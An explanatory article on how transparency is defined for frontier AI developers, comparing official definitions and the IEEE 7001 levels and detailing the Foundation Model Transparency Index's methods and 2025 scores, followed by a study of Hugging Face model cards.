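# How transparency is defined and measured for frontier AI systems and their developers

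## What does transparency mean when it is said of an AI developer?

In AI policy, transparency is how much outsiders can find out about a company's AI systems and how it builds them. Much of the argument over it concerns frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, and their developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These systems are built on foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and which other firms can then adapt to many tasks. A developer knows what went into its model, how much computing power the training took and what the safety tests found. Customers, regulators and researchers know some of this, mostly because the developer told them.

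Transparency is widely endorsed, but people mean different things by it. A survey cited in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) found the principle in 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, more often than any other. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) call it "a nebulous concept" in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a yearly scoring of large developers. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, see little agreement about what the word means, for whom and in what contexts. A company can call itself transparent because it labels its chatbot as a machine or because it publishes its training data, but outsiders learn different things from each.

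### The parts of a transparency claim

The claim "this company is transparent" is too vague to check unless it specifies who discloses information, what the information is about, who receives it, through what channel, and what the recipient is supposed to do with it.

Developers usually make the disclosures, but much of what people want to know is held by deployers, the organisations that use a model in a product or service. According to a comment in *Information Flow*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, developers are best placed to document what a model can and cannot do, and deployers can document the risks of a particular use once they have that information. When a hospital runs a chatbot for its patients, for example, the hospital cannot list the model's training data and the developer cannot know how ward staff use the answers.

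Wan and colleagues group the subjects of transparency by stage of the supply chain. The upstream subjects are the training inputs, namely data, human labour and computing power. The next group covers the model's capabilities, its risks and the measures against them. The downstream subjects are distribution, the rules for users and the effects on society. Transparency should also cover the company's own conduct, including who decides that a model is safe enough to release, what risk the company will accept and whether it keeps its earlier promises. These subjects are easy to leave off a list because they aren't facts about the technology.

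AI developers can disclose information to governments and other companies as well as to the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares the documents in which twelve companies set out how they will test for and handle severe risks. OpenAI committed to releasing information about its test results to the public. Microsoft committed to publishing a model's capabilities, limitations and risk classification, while withholding details that could help someone do harm. Amazon described sharing information about threats with government agencies and other companies, partly through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon scored 75% for this kind of sharing, while seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less. A company can therefore be quite open with governments while telling the public little. Governments and companies have accepted this difference.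 Under the commitments that developers signed at the Seoul summit in 2024, as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes them, the public gets general information and "trusted actors", including a developer's home government, get more.

How much transparency is enough depends on what the information is for. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026), in *Transparency as Answerability*, borrow an example from the legal scholar Margot Kaminski: a person with a right to have errors corrected has to see the errors, and a person with a right against discrimination has to see which factors went into the decision. Without this information, the rights are of little use. When Winfield and colleagues were drafting a technical standard on transparency, they found it hard to say what to require, or how to check for it, where they could not foresee what a group would want the information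 for.

Brännström and colleagues go further and define transparency entirely by recipient and purpose. They consider a system transparent to a role, such as a rejected job applicant or an auditor, to the degree that the system's structure contains answers to that role's legitimate questions. They distinguish between answers that don't exist and answers that exist where the role cannot reach them. For a frontier developer, the first would be a safety test that nobody ran, and the second a test whose result the company kept to itself. These look the same from outside, but publication fixes only the second. They developed their method on a recruitment tool in a Swedish municipality, so applying it to frontier developers is an extrapolation, but the distinction seems to hold up well. *LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for evaluating language models, contains a shorter version of the idea, that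 transparency is always "for someone". Anyone who accepts this has to name an audience before scoring a company's transparency.

### Disclosure, documentation and access

Information can leave a company through three channels. Disclosure means telling the public or a named party a particular fact. Documentation is a standing written record, such as a model card or system card (a report that accompanies a model and describes it) or a longer technical report. Access means that outsiders can directly examine the model, its data or the company's records, or question its staff.

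Suppose a developer tests whether its new model could help an amateur produce a dangerous pathogen, and announces on launch day that the model stayed below the company's danger threshold. From this disclosure, outsiders learn that a test took place and how the company interprets the result, and they can later hold the company to its statement. But they can't tell whether the test was hard or the threshold sensible.

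With documentation, the system card would state which tasks the model was given, how many attempts it had, whether its safeguards were on, how the graders marked the answers, how human experts did on the same tasks, and what score would have counted as dangerous. A specialist could then look for faults, such as half of the questions having appeared in the model's training data, but would still have to take the company's figures on trust.

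Access removes that last dependence. An outside laboratory gets the model and the test materials, so it can rerun the test, perhaps with a different result, or try harsher tests that the company had not thought of. But the public may learn nothing from this work if the laboratory has signed a confidentiality agreement. A company can therefore offer deep access with hardly any disclosure, and a study that looks only at published documents will miss that access.

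Winfield and colleagues describe a similar progression for the people who certify machines as safe. At the lowest level, certifiers see documents that show how the manufacturer checked the system. Higher levels may require the source code and everything needed to repeat the checks, including the origin of the training data if the system learns. In 2025, frontier developers did much better at the lower levels than at the higher ones. Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to report evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for anyone else to reproduce them, and only some let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately explained how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which is the fault the specialist in the example would look for.

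### Four official definitions

Public bodies have tried to define transparency. In Europe, the text closest to a general definition is in *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act, part of the Act's explanatory preamble. The American counterpart is in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out a transparency principle for the governments that adhere to it. The OECD revised that principle in 2024. The newest text is an international standard, ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025).

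| Text | Key words | What it includes | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, recital 27 | "developed and used in a way that allows appropriate traceability and explainability" | Telling people that they are dealing with AI, deployers what the system can do, and affected people what rights they have | The developer's conduct; testing by outsiders; researchers and the wider public as recipients |
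| NIST | "the extent to which information about an AI system and its outputs is available" | Design decisions, training data, the model's structure, intended uses, who decided on deployment and when | People who never interact with the system; any measure of how much is enough |
| OECD | "meaningful information, appropriate to the context, and consistent with the state of art" | Capabilities and limits, notice that AI is in use, plain reasons for an output, grounds for challenging it | Examination by outsiders; in general, source code and proprietary datasets |
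| ISO/IEC | "the property of a system that stakeholders receive relevant information about the system" | System, model and datasets, social and environmental context, governance and risk management, access to internal elements | A pass mark: it is a taxonomy of information elements |

The European wording appears in a recital, so it carries less legal weight than the Act's articles. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that recitals are not binding on their own, though courts and authorities use them to interpret the binding articles. This recital repeats the 2019 guidelines of an expert group appointed by the European Commission. It does not change the Act's binding duties, including the documentation that makers of general-purpose models must provide.

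NIST's definition covers perhaps the widest range of subjects for so short a text, including deployment decisions and who made them. Its audience is narrower, limited to individuals who interact with the system. This could exclude someone whose voice a fraudster has cloned with an AI tool, since that person may never have used it. NIST also asks organisations to weigh the cost of transparency and the protection of proprietary information. It is currently revising the framework.

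The exclusion of code and datasets comes from a separate explanatory page, OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)*, where the organisation concedes that the term "carries multiple meanings" and puts disclosure of AI use first. The OECD excludes code and datasets because they may be too complex to help anyone understand an outcome, and because they may be trade secrets. The complexity argument works for a bank customer who wants to know why a loan was refused, but works badly for a researcher, who might be able to read the code. Training data is also one of the subjects on which Wan and colleagues found developers most opaque. A company that kept its data private could still satisfy the OECD's reading by describing the data well, but would have a harder time if it gave no description.

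ISO/IEC's definition makes transparency a property of the system. This is odd, because publishing a report about a model changes nothing inside it, and two identical copies from companies with different disclosure habits would have different amounts of transparency. The standard's table of contents is broader, with headings for labour practices, governance, risk management and quality management, which are all things that organisations do. The definition also differs slightly from the one in the older ISO/IEC 22989, as quoted by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance services. The older text requires information to be "made available", whereas in the new text stakeholders "receive" it, so a published report that nobody can find would meet the old definition but probably not the new one.

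### IEEE 7001 and its levels

The engineers' association IEEE took the problem of audience more seriously than any of these. Its standard, IEEE 7001-2021, covers all kinds of autonomous systems, from robots to software. The AI Standards Hub's entry, *IEEE 7001-2021*, dates the standard to March 2022, and the OECD's catalogue entry of the same name lists chatbots among the systems covered. Winfield and colleagues, who helped write the standard, described the draft in detail.

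They define transparency as a "transfer of information" to a stakeholder from the system "or its designers". The information must be honest, bear on the causes of some action, decision or behaviour, and come in a form that is meaningful to the recipient. The definition therefore covers information from the company, but only if it bears on causes. It excludes the energy that a training run consumed, for instance, because that does not explain any particular output.

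The standard then sorts stakeholders into five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each group has its own scale from 0 to 5. A level is a concrete requirement, and the assessor only has to decide whether the required thing is demonstrably there. In the abbreviated version for robots that Winfield and colleagues print, the scale for accident investigators runs like this:

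1. The robot carries a device that records its surroundings before and during an accident.
2. It keeps a time-stamped log of sensor readings, user commands and its own movements.
3. The log follows an open or industry standard and also records high-level decisions.
4. The log gives the reasons for those decisions.
5. The designers supply tools that help investigators visualise the log.

These levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also meets level 3, but the levels for users are not. For users, level 1 is a manual, level 2 is an interactive simulation, level 3 is a function that answers "why did you just do that?" and level 4 is one that answers "what would you do if...?" A manufacturer may therefore offer the simulation without the manual. Level 5 for users is blank in the draft. The working group set level 1 at roughly what a well-designed product already offered at the time, and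 deliberately put some of the higher levels beyond existing technology.

One of the worked examples is RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with an internet connection and a chatbot inside. It reaches levels 1 and 2 for users, because parents get a manual and an online visual guide. It reaches level 1 for the general public, because it announces that it is a robot when it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for certifiers, investigators and lawyers. These levels are not combined into a single score. A product complies if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues consider it misleading to say only that a system "is compliant" and want to see its levels for every group. The level a product should reach for each group depends on an assessment of the harm it could do. IEEE SA's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the association's summary of the published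 standard, confirms that there are five levels for each category of stakeholder.

The scheme's levels 3 and 4 for users are awkward to apply to a frontier developer. When they were drafted, robots could not yet answer the kinds of question they describe. A present-day chatbot answers both kinds immediately and fluently, so an assessor who checks whether the function is present will mark the requirement as met, even though the answer may not match what went on inside the network. Brännström and colleagues warn that explanations can satisfy people without any grounding in the system's actual decision process. The IEEE definition requires honesty, which would exclude a false explanation, but checking that the function is present will not detect one.

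### Openness, explainability and interpretability

Openness and transparency are different, though people often use the words as synonyms. Openness here means publicly releasing at least a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Anyone can then run and test the model without asking permission, but releasing the weights does not disclose the data sources or who approved the release. In Wan and colleagues' results, the open developers IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points out of 100 for transparency, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, also open, averaged 30. Writer, which is not listed among the open developers in that comparison, scored in the top group.

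Explainability and interpretability concern how a model arrives at its output and what the output means, but sources define the two terms differently. NIST uses explainability for the mechanisms underlying a system's operation and interpretability for the meaning of its output to the user. Smith and colleagues use the words almost the other way round, defining interpretability as the study of a model's internal workings and explainability as a justification that a person can follow. Sources also disagree on how these ideas relate to transparency. NIST treats all three as separate characteristics that support one another, where transparency can show what happened, explainability how, and interpretability why. Recital 27 of the EU Act treats explainability as one component of transparency, while Winfield and colleagues define it as the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts.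 Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) compared the AI Act, then still a proposal, with the research field of explainable AI and found that the two differed fundamentally on both terms. They wanted the definitions aligned so that engineers would build what the law required.

What a developer discloses is different from what anyone understands about its model. A company could publish its data, code and weights and still be unable to tell a user why the model gave a certain answer, because nobody knows. The group that drafted the IEEE standard discussed whether a neural network is transparent if one can inspect every part of it but not understand how the whole behaves, and Winfield and colleagues leave the question open. It seems fairer to judge a developer's disclosure separately from how well its model is understood, because otherwise a company that hides what it knows gets the same mark as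 one that has disclosed everything but can't explain what science doesn't yet understand.

### The system and the company

*LLM-FACETS* treats transparency as a quality of a system. Its definition covers whether a model can signal its own uncertainty, whether its statements can be traced to source documents, and whether the methods that score it can be audited. An evaluator could examine much of this using only the product, without learning anything about the firm that made it.

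Developer transparency concerns the company rather than its models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave Microsoft the highest mark, 90%, for explaining how its safety framework fits into the firm's wider governance and for committing to a review every six months. Neither fact could be learned by inspecting a Microsoft model. Reports under the Hiroshima reporting framework, which the OECD lists in *AI Risk & Accountability*, likewise come from organisations. Wan and colleagues argue that AI measurement has focused on the technology and neglected the companies whose decisions and incentives shape that technology.

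A developer and its systems can differ in how transparent they are. A developer might write an excellent card for every model it sells but say nothing about a model that only its own staff use, or about the meeting at which managers overruled a safety team. It might also publish its governance rules in full and release a chatbot that never cites a source. Some studies assess both together. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compares 39 language models and includes "provider transparency" among its criteria, which is not unreasonable, since an office that chooses a model also chooses a supplier. Readers of such a ranking have to check whether each item describes the model or its developer.

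Because transparency has so many meanings, researchers can approach it in two ways. In the definitional approach, they decide what transparency means and which items count before they look at what developers do. In the observational approach, they first record what developers reveal and then derive categories, or the concept itself, from that record.

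## How does the Foundation Model Transparency Index turn transparency into a score?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known example of the definitional approach. A team of researchers, mostly at Stanford, Princeton and MIT, started it in 2023. They wrote 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer might disclose, and a company gets one point for every yes. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the journal version of their first paper, describes this kind of number as a composite index, which measures a complex construct so that people can score and rank companies. The team has published three editions, in October 2023, May 2024 and December 2025. The 2025 edition was still the latest in early December 2026.

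### What earns a point

Each question, which the researchers call an indicator, has a name, a short definition and notes on what would satisfy it. Since 2025, each has also had a sample answer. In the 2025 edition, 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, 30 model indicators cover the model itself and its release, and 36 downstream indicators cover how people use it and what the developer does about problems.

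Every indicator is worth one point, so a subject's weight depends on how many indicators cover it. Data has 20: 12 on how the developer acquired it, three on how the developer processed it and five on what it contains. A developer that discloses nothing about its data therefore can't score above 80 out of 100, while one that has no public policy on protecting whistleblowers loses only one point for that.

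"Basic model properties" is one of the strict indicators. The developer has to state the model's input types, output types, size, components and architecture. All five are required, but the details can be rough. One significant figure is enough for the size, and an incomplete description is enough for the architecture. The sample answer, for an imaginary text model with 70 billion parameters, is only a few lines long.

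Anthropic disclosed the kinds of input and output for Claude 4 but declined to give the number of parameters or the architecture. In the *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) published with the scores, the researchers gave it 0 on the indicator covering these details. Anthropic objected that the researchers should either award the point or split the indicator into its parts. Splitting it seems reasonable, because Anthropic gets the same mark as a company that discloses nothing. Anthropic also lost the next point for withholding the same information. That indicator requires the architecture in enough detail for an outsider to build the model, and Anthropic complained that it was a duplicate.

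The indicator on web crawling is much easier to satisfy. A crawler is a program that collects web pages, in this case for training data. The developer has to name its crawler and explain how website owners can block it, including whether it obeys robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. Anthropic named ClaudeBot and earned the point. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that OpenAI named GPTBot and also earned it. Neither company had to reveal which sites it crawled or how many pages it collected. The disclosure helps a newspaper block the crawler but gives researchers almost no information about what the model learned from.

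Under these rules, a point can depend on a developer's exact wording. In its system card for Claude 4, Anthropic wrote that it had used several methods of cleaning and filtering data, "including deduplication and classification". To earn the point for data processing, a developer must disclose all of its methods. Stanford CRFM did not award the point, partly because "including" suggests that there were others.

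Some scoring decisions are closer. The first indicator covers how a developer acquired its data, and its notes list the possible methods, such as crawling, licensing, paying people to write new material and generating text with other models. Anthropic received the point for mentioning public web pages, non-public data from third parties, data from paid contractors and from users who had opted in, and data that it generated itself. OpenAI mentioned public information, information from partners, and information that users, trainers and researchers "provide or generate". Stanford CRFM found this too unclear and gave it 0. Anthropic's answer is fuller, so the difference isn't arbitrary, but a stricter scorer could have given both 0.

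Companies can also score 0 after disclosing quite different amounts of information. Anthropic and OpenAI both got 0 on the question of who supplied their computing power. Anthropic pointed to its public agreements with Google and Amazon without specifying which of them it used to train Claude Opus 4, while OpenAI disclosed nothing.

### How the researchers collect the answers

The 2025 edition took a year to produce. An advisory board and outside researchers reviewed the new indicators, and then, in late April 2025, Wan and colleagues asked 23 developers each for a report on their practices. The team wanted companies with prominent models and a mix of business types, countries and kinds of model. It left out universities and non-profits, whose practices differ from those of businesses, and companies that had released no foundation model in 2025.

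Seven companies agreed to write reports. The team chose six more to score without a report: Anthropic and xAI because they were at the technical frontier, DeepSeek and Alibaba as leading Chinese developers, Mistral to represent Europe, and Midjourney to represent image models. The remaining companies got no score. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined to take part. One company said it did not regard itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

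The index scores each company on one flagship model, which the team chose in May 2025 based on the resources behind it, its capabilities and its effect on society. OpenAI's score is for o3, Google's for Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's for Claude 4. The score does not reflect whether a developer is more or less open about its other models.

The companies that wrote their own reports had four weeks to answer all 100 questions and could ask for up to two more weeks. For the other six, the researchers searched company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings, while an AI agent searched in parallel. A Chinese-speaking member of the team read the material that DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published in English. Only the companies that wrote their own reports could include facts that were not already public.

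Two members of the team then scored every answer independently. Their scores matched on about 89% of the 1,300 answers (100 indicators for each of 13 companies). The scorers discussed the rest until they agreed on a score and a written reason for it.

Every company, including those that had not written a report, then received its provisional scores and had a week to reply. Many replied at length, by email and video meeting. A company could point out something the scorers had missed, reword an answer or disclose something new. On average, companies clarified or changed their answers on 18.9 indicators, and scores rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company that sells language models to businesses, gained 19 points. A final score therefore reflects what a company disclosed after several weeks of prompting by people who told it exactly what was missing. The prompting is good for disclosure,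 since the final reports are public, but it makes the score a poor guide to what the company would have published unprompted.

The researchers publish every mark with the answer it is based on, so anyone who disagrees with a decision can find it and recalculate the total. They do not let others issue scores in the name of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, and they warn in its data repository that only the marks they assign themselves are validated.

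### The first two editions

For the first edition, in October 2023, the team drew its 100 indicators from the research literature on AI transparency. It compiled public information about ten companies, scored them and let them contest their scores. The average was 37 out of 100. *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the launch announcement from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports top scores of 47 to 54. Meta scored highest with 54 and Amazon lowest with 12.

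Although these scores were low, 82 of the 100 indicators were each met by at least one company, so most of the indicators covered information that some developer was willing to publish. Wan and colleagues report that the list of indicators also influenced the EU AI Act's transparency requirements for general-purpose models and a bill in the US Congress, the Foundation Model Transparency Act.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the second edition, came six months after the first and used the same 100 indicators, such as whether a developer discloses the wages it pays for work on its data. This time the team asked companies to submit reports, and 14 of the 19 it contacted did so. The average score rose to 58 and the highest to 85.

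Much of that rise came from the new procedure. The companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average, according to Wan and colleagues. This information accounted for about half the points earned by AI21 Labs, Writer (an American company that sells AI to businesses) and the German developer Aleph Alpha. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used. Others explained that they employed no people to produce training data, which is useful to know but took little effort to disclose. The second edition showed that developers will release a fair amount of information if someone asks precise questions and publishes a ranking, but not that their usual disclosure practices had improved by half in six months.

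### The 2025 revision

Only nine of the third edition's 100 indicators carried over unchanged. The researchers derived 36 from old ones by modifying, splitting or merging them, and the other 55 were new.

One reason was that companies could score points on some of the old questions with useless answers. In the first two editions, a company could get a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues give the example of a developer that describes its language model as capable of "text generation", which is true of every language model. Under the new indicator, a company must disclose the specific capabilities it worked to improve in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. Seven of the 13 companies met this standard.

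The team also tightened its rule on reproducible evaluations, which now requires the developer to release both the code and the exact prompts it gave the model. Twelve companies published results on their model's capabilities in 2025, but only AI21 Labs and IBM met the requirement.

The researchers also made some questions easier, partly after talking to the companies. They had asked for every source of training data and the companies didn't answer, so the researchers now ask for the five largest. A company that rents its computers may depend on the cloud provider to know how much water or energy they used, so it can now earn the point by explaining what information it lacks and why. If a company's contracts forbid it to reveal what it pays for licensed data, it can earn that point by saying so. This is fair to the companies, but it means that a company can earn the point for water use without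 giving a figure.

Parts of the 2023 list were out of date. It had no indicator for the standard protocols that connect AI agents to other software, for instance, so the team added one, along with several on training data that other models generate. The team also matched the data indicators to the template that the EU's AI Office gives developers for summarising their training data, so that later editions could detect any effect of the EU's AI law.

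The last group of changes shifted the index's focus from the model towards the company. New indicators cover the disclosure of an organisation chart with the number of people on each team, a roadmap of future models, the body that reviews a model before release, and the developer's commitments to governments. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer provided the chart.

### The 2025 scores

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the third edition on 9 December. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's results page, gives an average score of 41, 17 points lower than in 2024 and 4 higher than in 2023. The questions, the companies and the way of gathering answers all changed between editions, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall reflects the companies' behaviour. The six companies that appear in all three editions averaged about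 36 in 2023, 54 in 2024 and 43 in 2025.

Wan and colleagues give two different scores each for Anthropic (43 and 46) and Meta (28 and 31). Only the higher scores are consistent with the published average of 40.69 and the published changes since 2024.

| Developer | Model scored in 2025 | Weights | Who wrote the 2025 report | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | – | 64 | 95 |
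| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | – | – | 32 |
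| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | – | – | 14 |

The three highest-scoring companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell comparatively modest models to businesses and are not frontier developers. Only IBM and Writer answered the question about cost. IBM put the whole cost of a Granite 3 model with 8 billion parameters at $10 million, and Writer put the cost of its model at $7–8 million. The researchers' sample answer to that question describes a hypothetical developer that spent $200 million.

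IBM's score of 95 is the highest in the index's history, and the company satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Wan and colleagues see the wide range of scores as a sign that transparency is largely a company's own choice. This is convincing for companies like IBM but less so for frontier developers. Anthropic has the highest score among them, 46, and nobody has tested what they would lose by publishing more. IBM may have less to lose, and its customers have more reason to ask for information, because a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on that model's risks.

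A company's business model seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses average 68, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers average 30, and the two consumer companies, Meta and Midjourney, average 23. But Amazon is in the first group and scored 39, so selling mainly to businesses doesn't guarantee a high score.

The scores of several long-standing participants changed substantially between 2024 and 2025. IBM gained 31 points, spread over all three domains. Meta lost 29. Its technical report for Llama 2 had listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted, but it published no such report for Llama 4. Mistral lost 37, partly because its flagship changed from an open-weight model to a closed one. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. Even AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Among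 the six long-standing participants, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to fifth.

### What companies disclose and what they keep to themselves

Companies scored lowest on the upstream indicators, satisfying an average of 9.2 out of 34, compared with 13.8 of the 30 model indicators and 17.8 of the 36 downstream indicators. IBM satisfied every upstream indicator, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. The table below gives the share of indicators that IBM and five better-known developers satisfied on the larger subjects, along with the average for all 13 companies.

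| Subject | Indicators | All 13 | IBM | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring data | 12 | 31% | 100% | 25% | 33% | 8% | 33% | 0% |
| Properties of the data | 5 | 15% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Computing power | 9 | 26% | 100% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 22% | 11% |
| Model information | 4 | 38% | 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Access to the model | 4 | 40% | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
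| Capabilities | 4 | 40% | 75% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Risks | 5 | 32% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model | 5 | 37% | 80% | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Release | 8 | 69% | 100% | 75% | 88% | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| Usage data | 5 | 25% | 80% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Impact | 7 | 29% | 86% | 29% | 29% | 14% | 14% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 7 | 43% | 100% | 57% | 43% | 71% | 29% | 0% |
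| Rules for the model's behaviour | 4 | 67% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Rules for users | 5 | 69% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Safeguards for deployers | 5 | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% | 40% |

Companies scored low on even very basic questions about data. Eight of the 13 satisfied none of the five indicators on the data's properties, such as its size and mix of languages. Only IBM named the sources from which it licenses data, although journalists have reported on many such deals. Nine companies disclosed who provided their computing power, but seven of them said only that they owned the machines. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much computing the final training run took. Wan and colleagues note that the developers whose models used the most computing power, according to estimates from the research group Epoch AI, were also the most secretive about it.

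Companies disclosed more about capabilities, since good test results help sell a model. But no company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so outsiders can't tell whether a model scored well only because it was trained on the answers. This omission weakens the capability results that twelve of the companies published, although each of them loses only one point for it.

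Anthropic and OpenAI did much better on safety than on the index as a whole. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models for risks before release and published the results when they released them. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked. These three satisfied the same number of the five indicators on safeguards, while xAI satisfied none. For someone who mainly wants to know what a developer has done about dangerous capabilities, these indicators are more useful than the total, where OpenAI's silence about data and computing power outweighs its answers on risk.

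Nearly all the companies disclosed the documents that go with selling a product, and all 13 published terms of use, a log of changes to the model, and the uses they permit and forbid. But no company gave detailed statistics on how much people used its flagship model. The privacy policies of companies including Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI also leave unclear what happens to a user's words in the training data after the user asks for their deletion. Anthropic did better than most on usage because it had published studies of a million conversations and of the kinds of work people do with Claude.

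### The Frontier Model Forum and open developers

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46. Microsoft, also a member, declined to take part. DeepSeek is the only non-member with a score in that range. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but have no reason to aim for the top. They know of no evidence that the forum coordinates what its members disclose.

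The Foundation Model Transparency Index also compares pairs of companies by the share of the 100 indicators on which both have the same mark. For Anthropic and OpenAI this share is 0.85. Anthropic satisfied 13 indicators that OpenAI did not. OpenAI satisfied two that Anthropic did not, by disclosing the terms of its programme for rewarding people who find flaws and a sufficient policy on deleting data. Amazon and Google matched on 82 indicators. Of the other 18, Google satisfied ten and Amazon eight.

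The measure makes secretive companies look alike because it counts two zeros as a match. Midjourney and xAI, with 14 points each, would have matched on at least 72 indicators even if they had no disclosure in common. Meta matched each of the other four forum members on fewer than 70, which is therefore more informative. Its total is close to theirs, but it earned its points on different indicators. It released its weights and described its model quite well, but disclosed far less about safeguards.

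The five developers with open weights average 50, against about 35 for the eight closed ones, and they lead in all three domains. But Stanford CRFM points out that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are all in the bottom half. The open developers' advantage also depends heavily on IBM, without which they average 39.

Two other gaps also shrink without IBM. American companies average 43 and the rest 35.5, but the American average drops to 36.5 without IBM. Companies that have signed at least part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI average 45 and the others about 34, but the signatories' average drops to 38 without IBM. Wan and colleagues doubt that the code had affected the scores by then, because it was published while they were already working on the index. Only one difference between groups stays large when IBM is left out: companies that sell only to businesses average 59, while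 those that also serve consumers average 30. The higher average is based on three companies.

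## What can be learned by recording what developers publish?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows what companies will reveal when researchers send them 100 precise questions and publish a ranking. Most people can't do that and have to rely on model cards, company websites and search results. Several groups of researchers have used only this public material, without asking companies for new information, so their results are closer to what an ordinary outsider can learn. The researchers still had to decide some things in advance, such as which documents to read and what to record, and some groups decided much more than others.

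### Model cards on Hugging Face in 2022

Hugging Face is a website where developers share AI models for others to download. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed every model card on the site as of 1 October 2022, two months before ChatGPT appeared. Only 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of all downloads. The cards came from 6,392 accounts, so the results show how a large community documented its models but provide little evidence about today's frontier developers.

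Liang and colleagues fixed their list of sections in advance, taking seven from Hugging Face's template and the academic proposal behind it: training, evaluation, uses, limitations, environmental impact, citation and how to get started. Because developers title their sections differently, a program searched both titles and text for keywords. A mention of CO2, for example, put a passage under environmental impact. The program assigned about 90% of the sections to a category. This figure doesn't show how many were assigned correctly, though Liang and colleagues treat it as evidence that the method is reliable.

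| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they trained a model, but rarely how well it worked or where it failed. Adjusted for model type, the share of model cards with a training section rose by about 0.2 percentage points a week, while the share with a limitations section fell by nearly 0.3 points.

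A section could be filled in without the developer having decided to disclose anything. Of the 639 sections on environmental impact, 542 contained standard text that two automatic model-building tools insert. The emissions figures may still be useful, but they reflect the tools' defaults more than the developers' openness.

For the second half of the analysis, the researchers derived the categories from the documents. They split four of the sections into sentences, and a language model turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning. A clustering program then grouped sentences with similar numbers. The researchers merged groups that seemed to cover the same subject, then named each resulting group.

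One theme was the disclaimer, such as a warning that a medical model is not a diagnostic tool. Disclaimers appeared in 11.6% of all completed limitations sections, but in 89.2% of those for the 100 most downloaded models. A checklist of technical limitations could easily have missed them. But because this method only groups what people wrote, it can't reveal a subject that no card mentions. The researchers needed a fixed list of subjects to find that 98% of cards had nothing on environmental impact.

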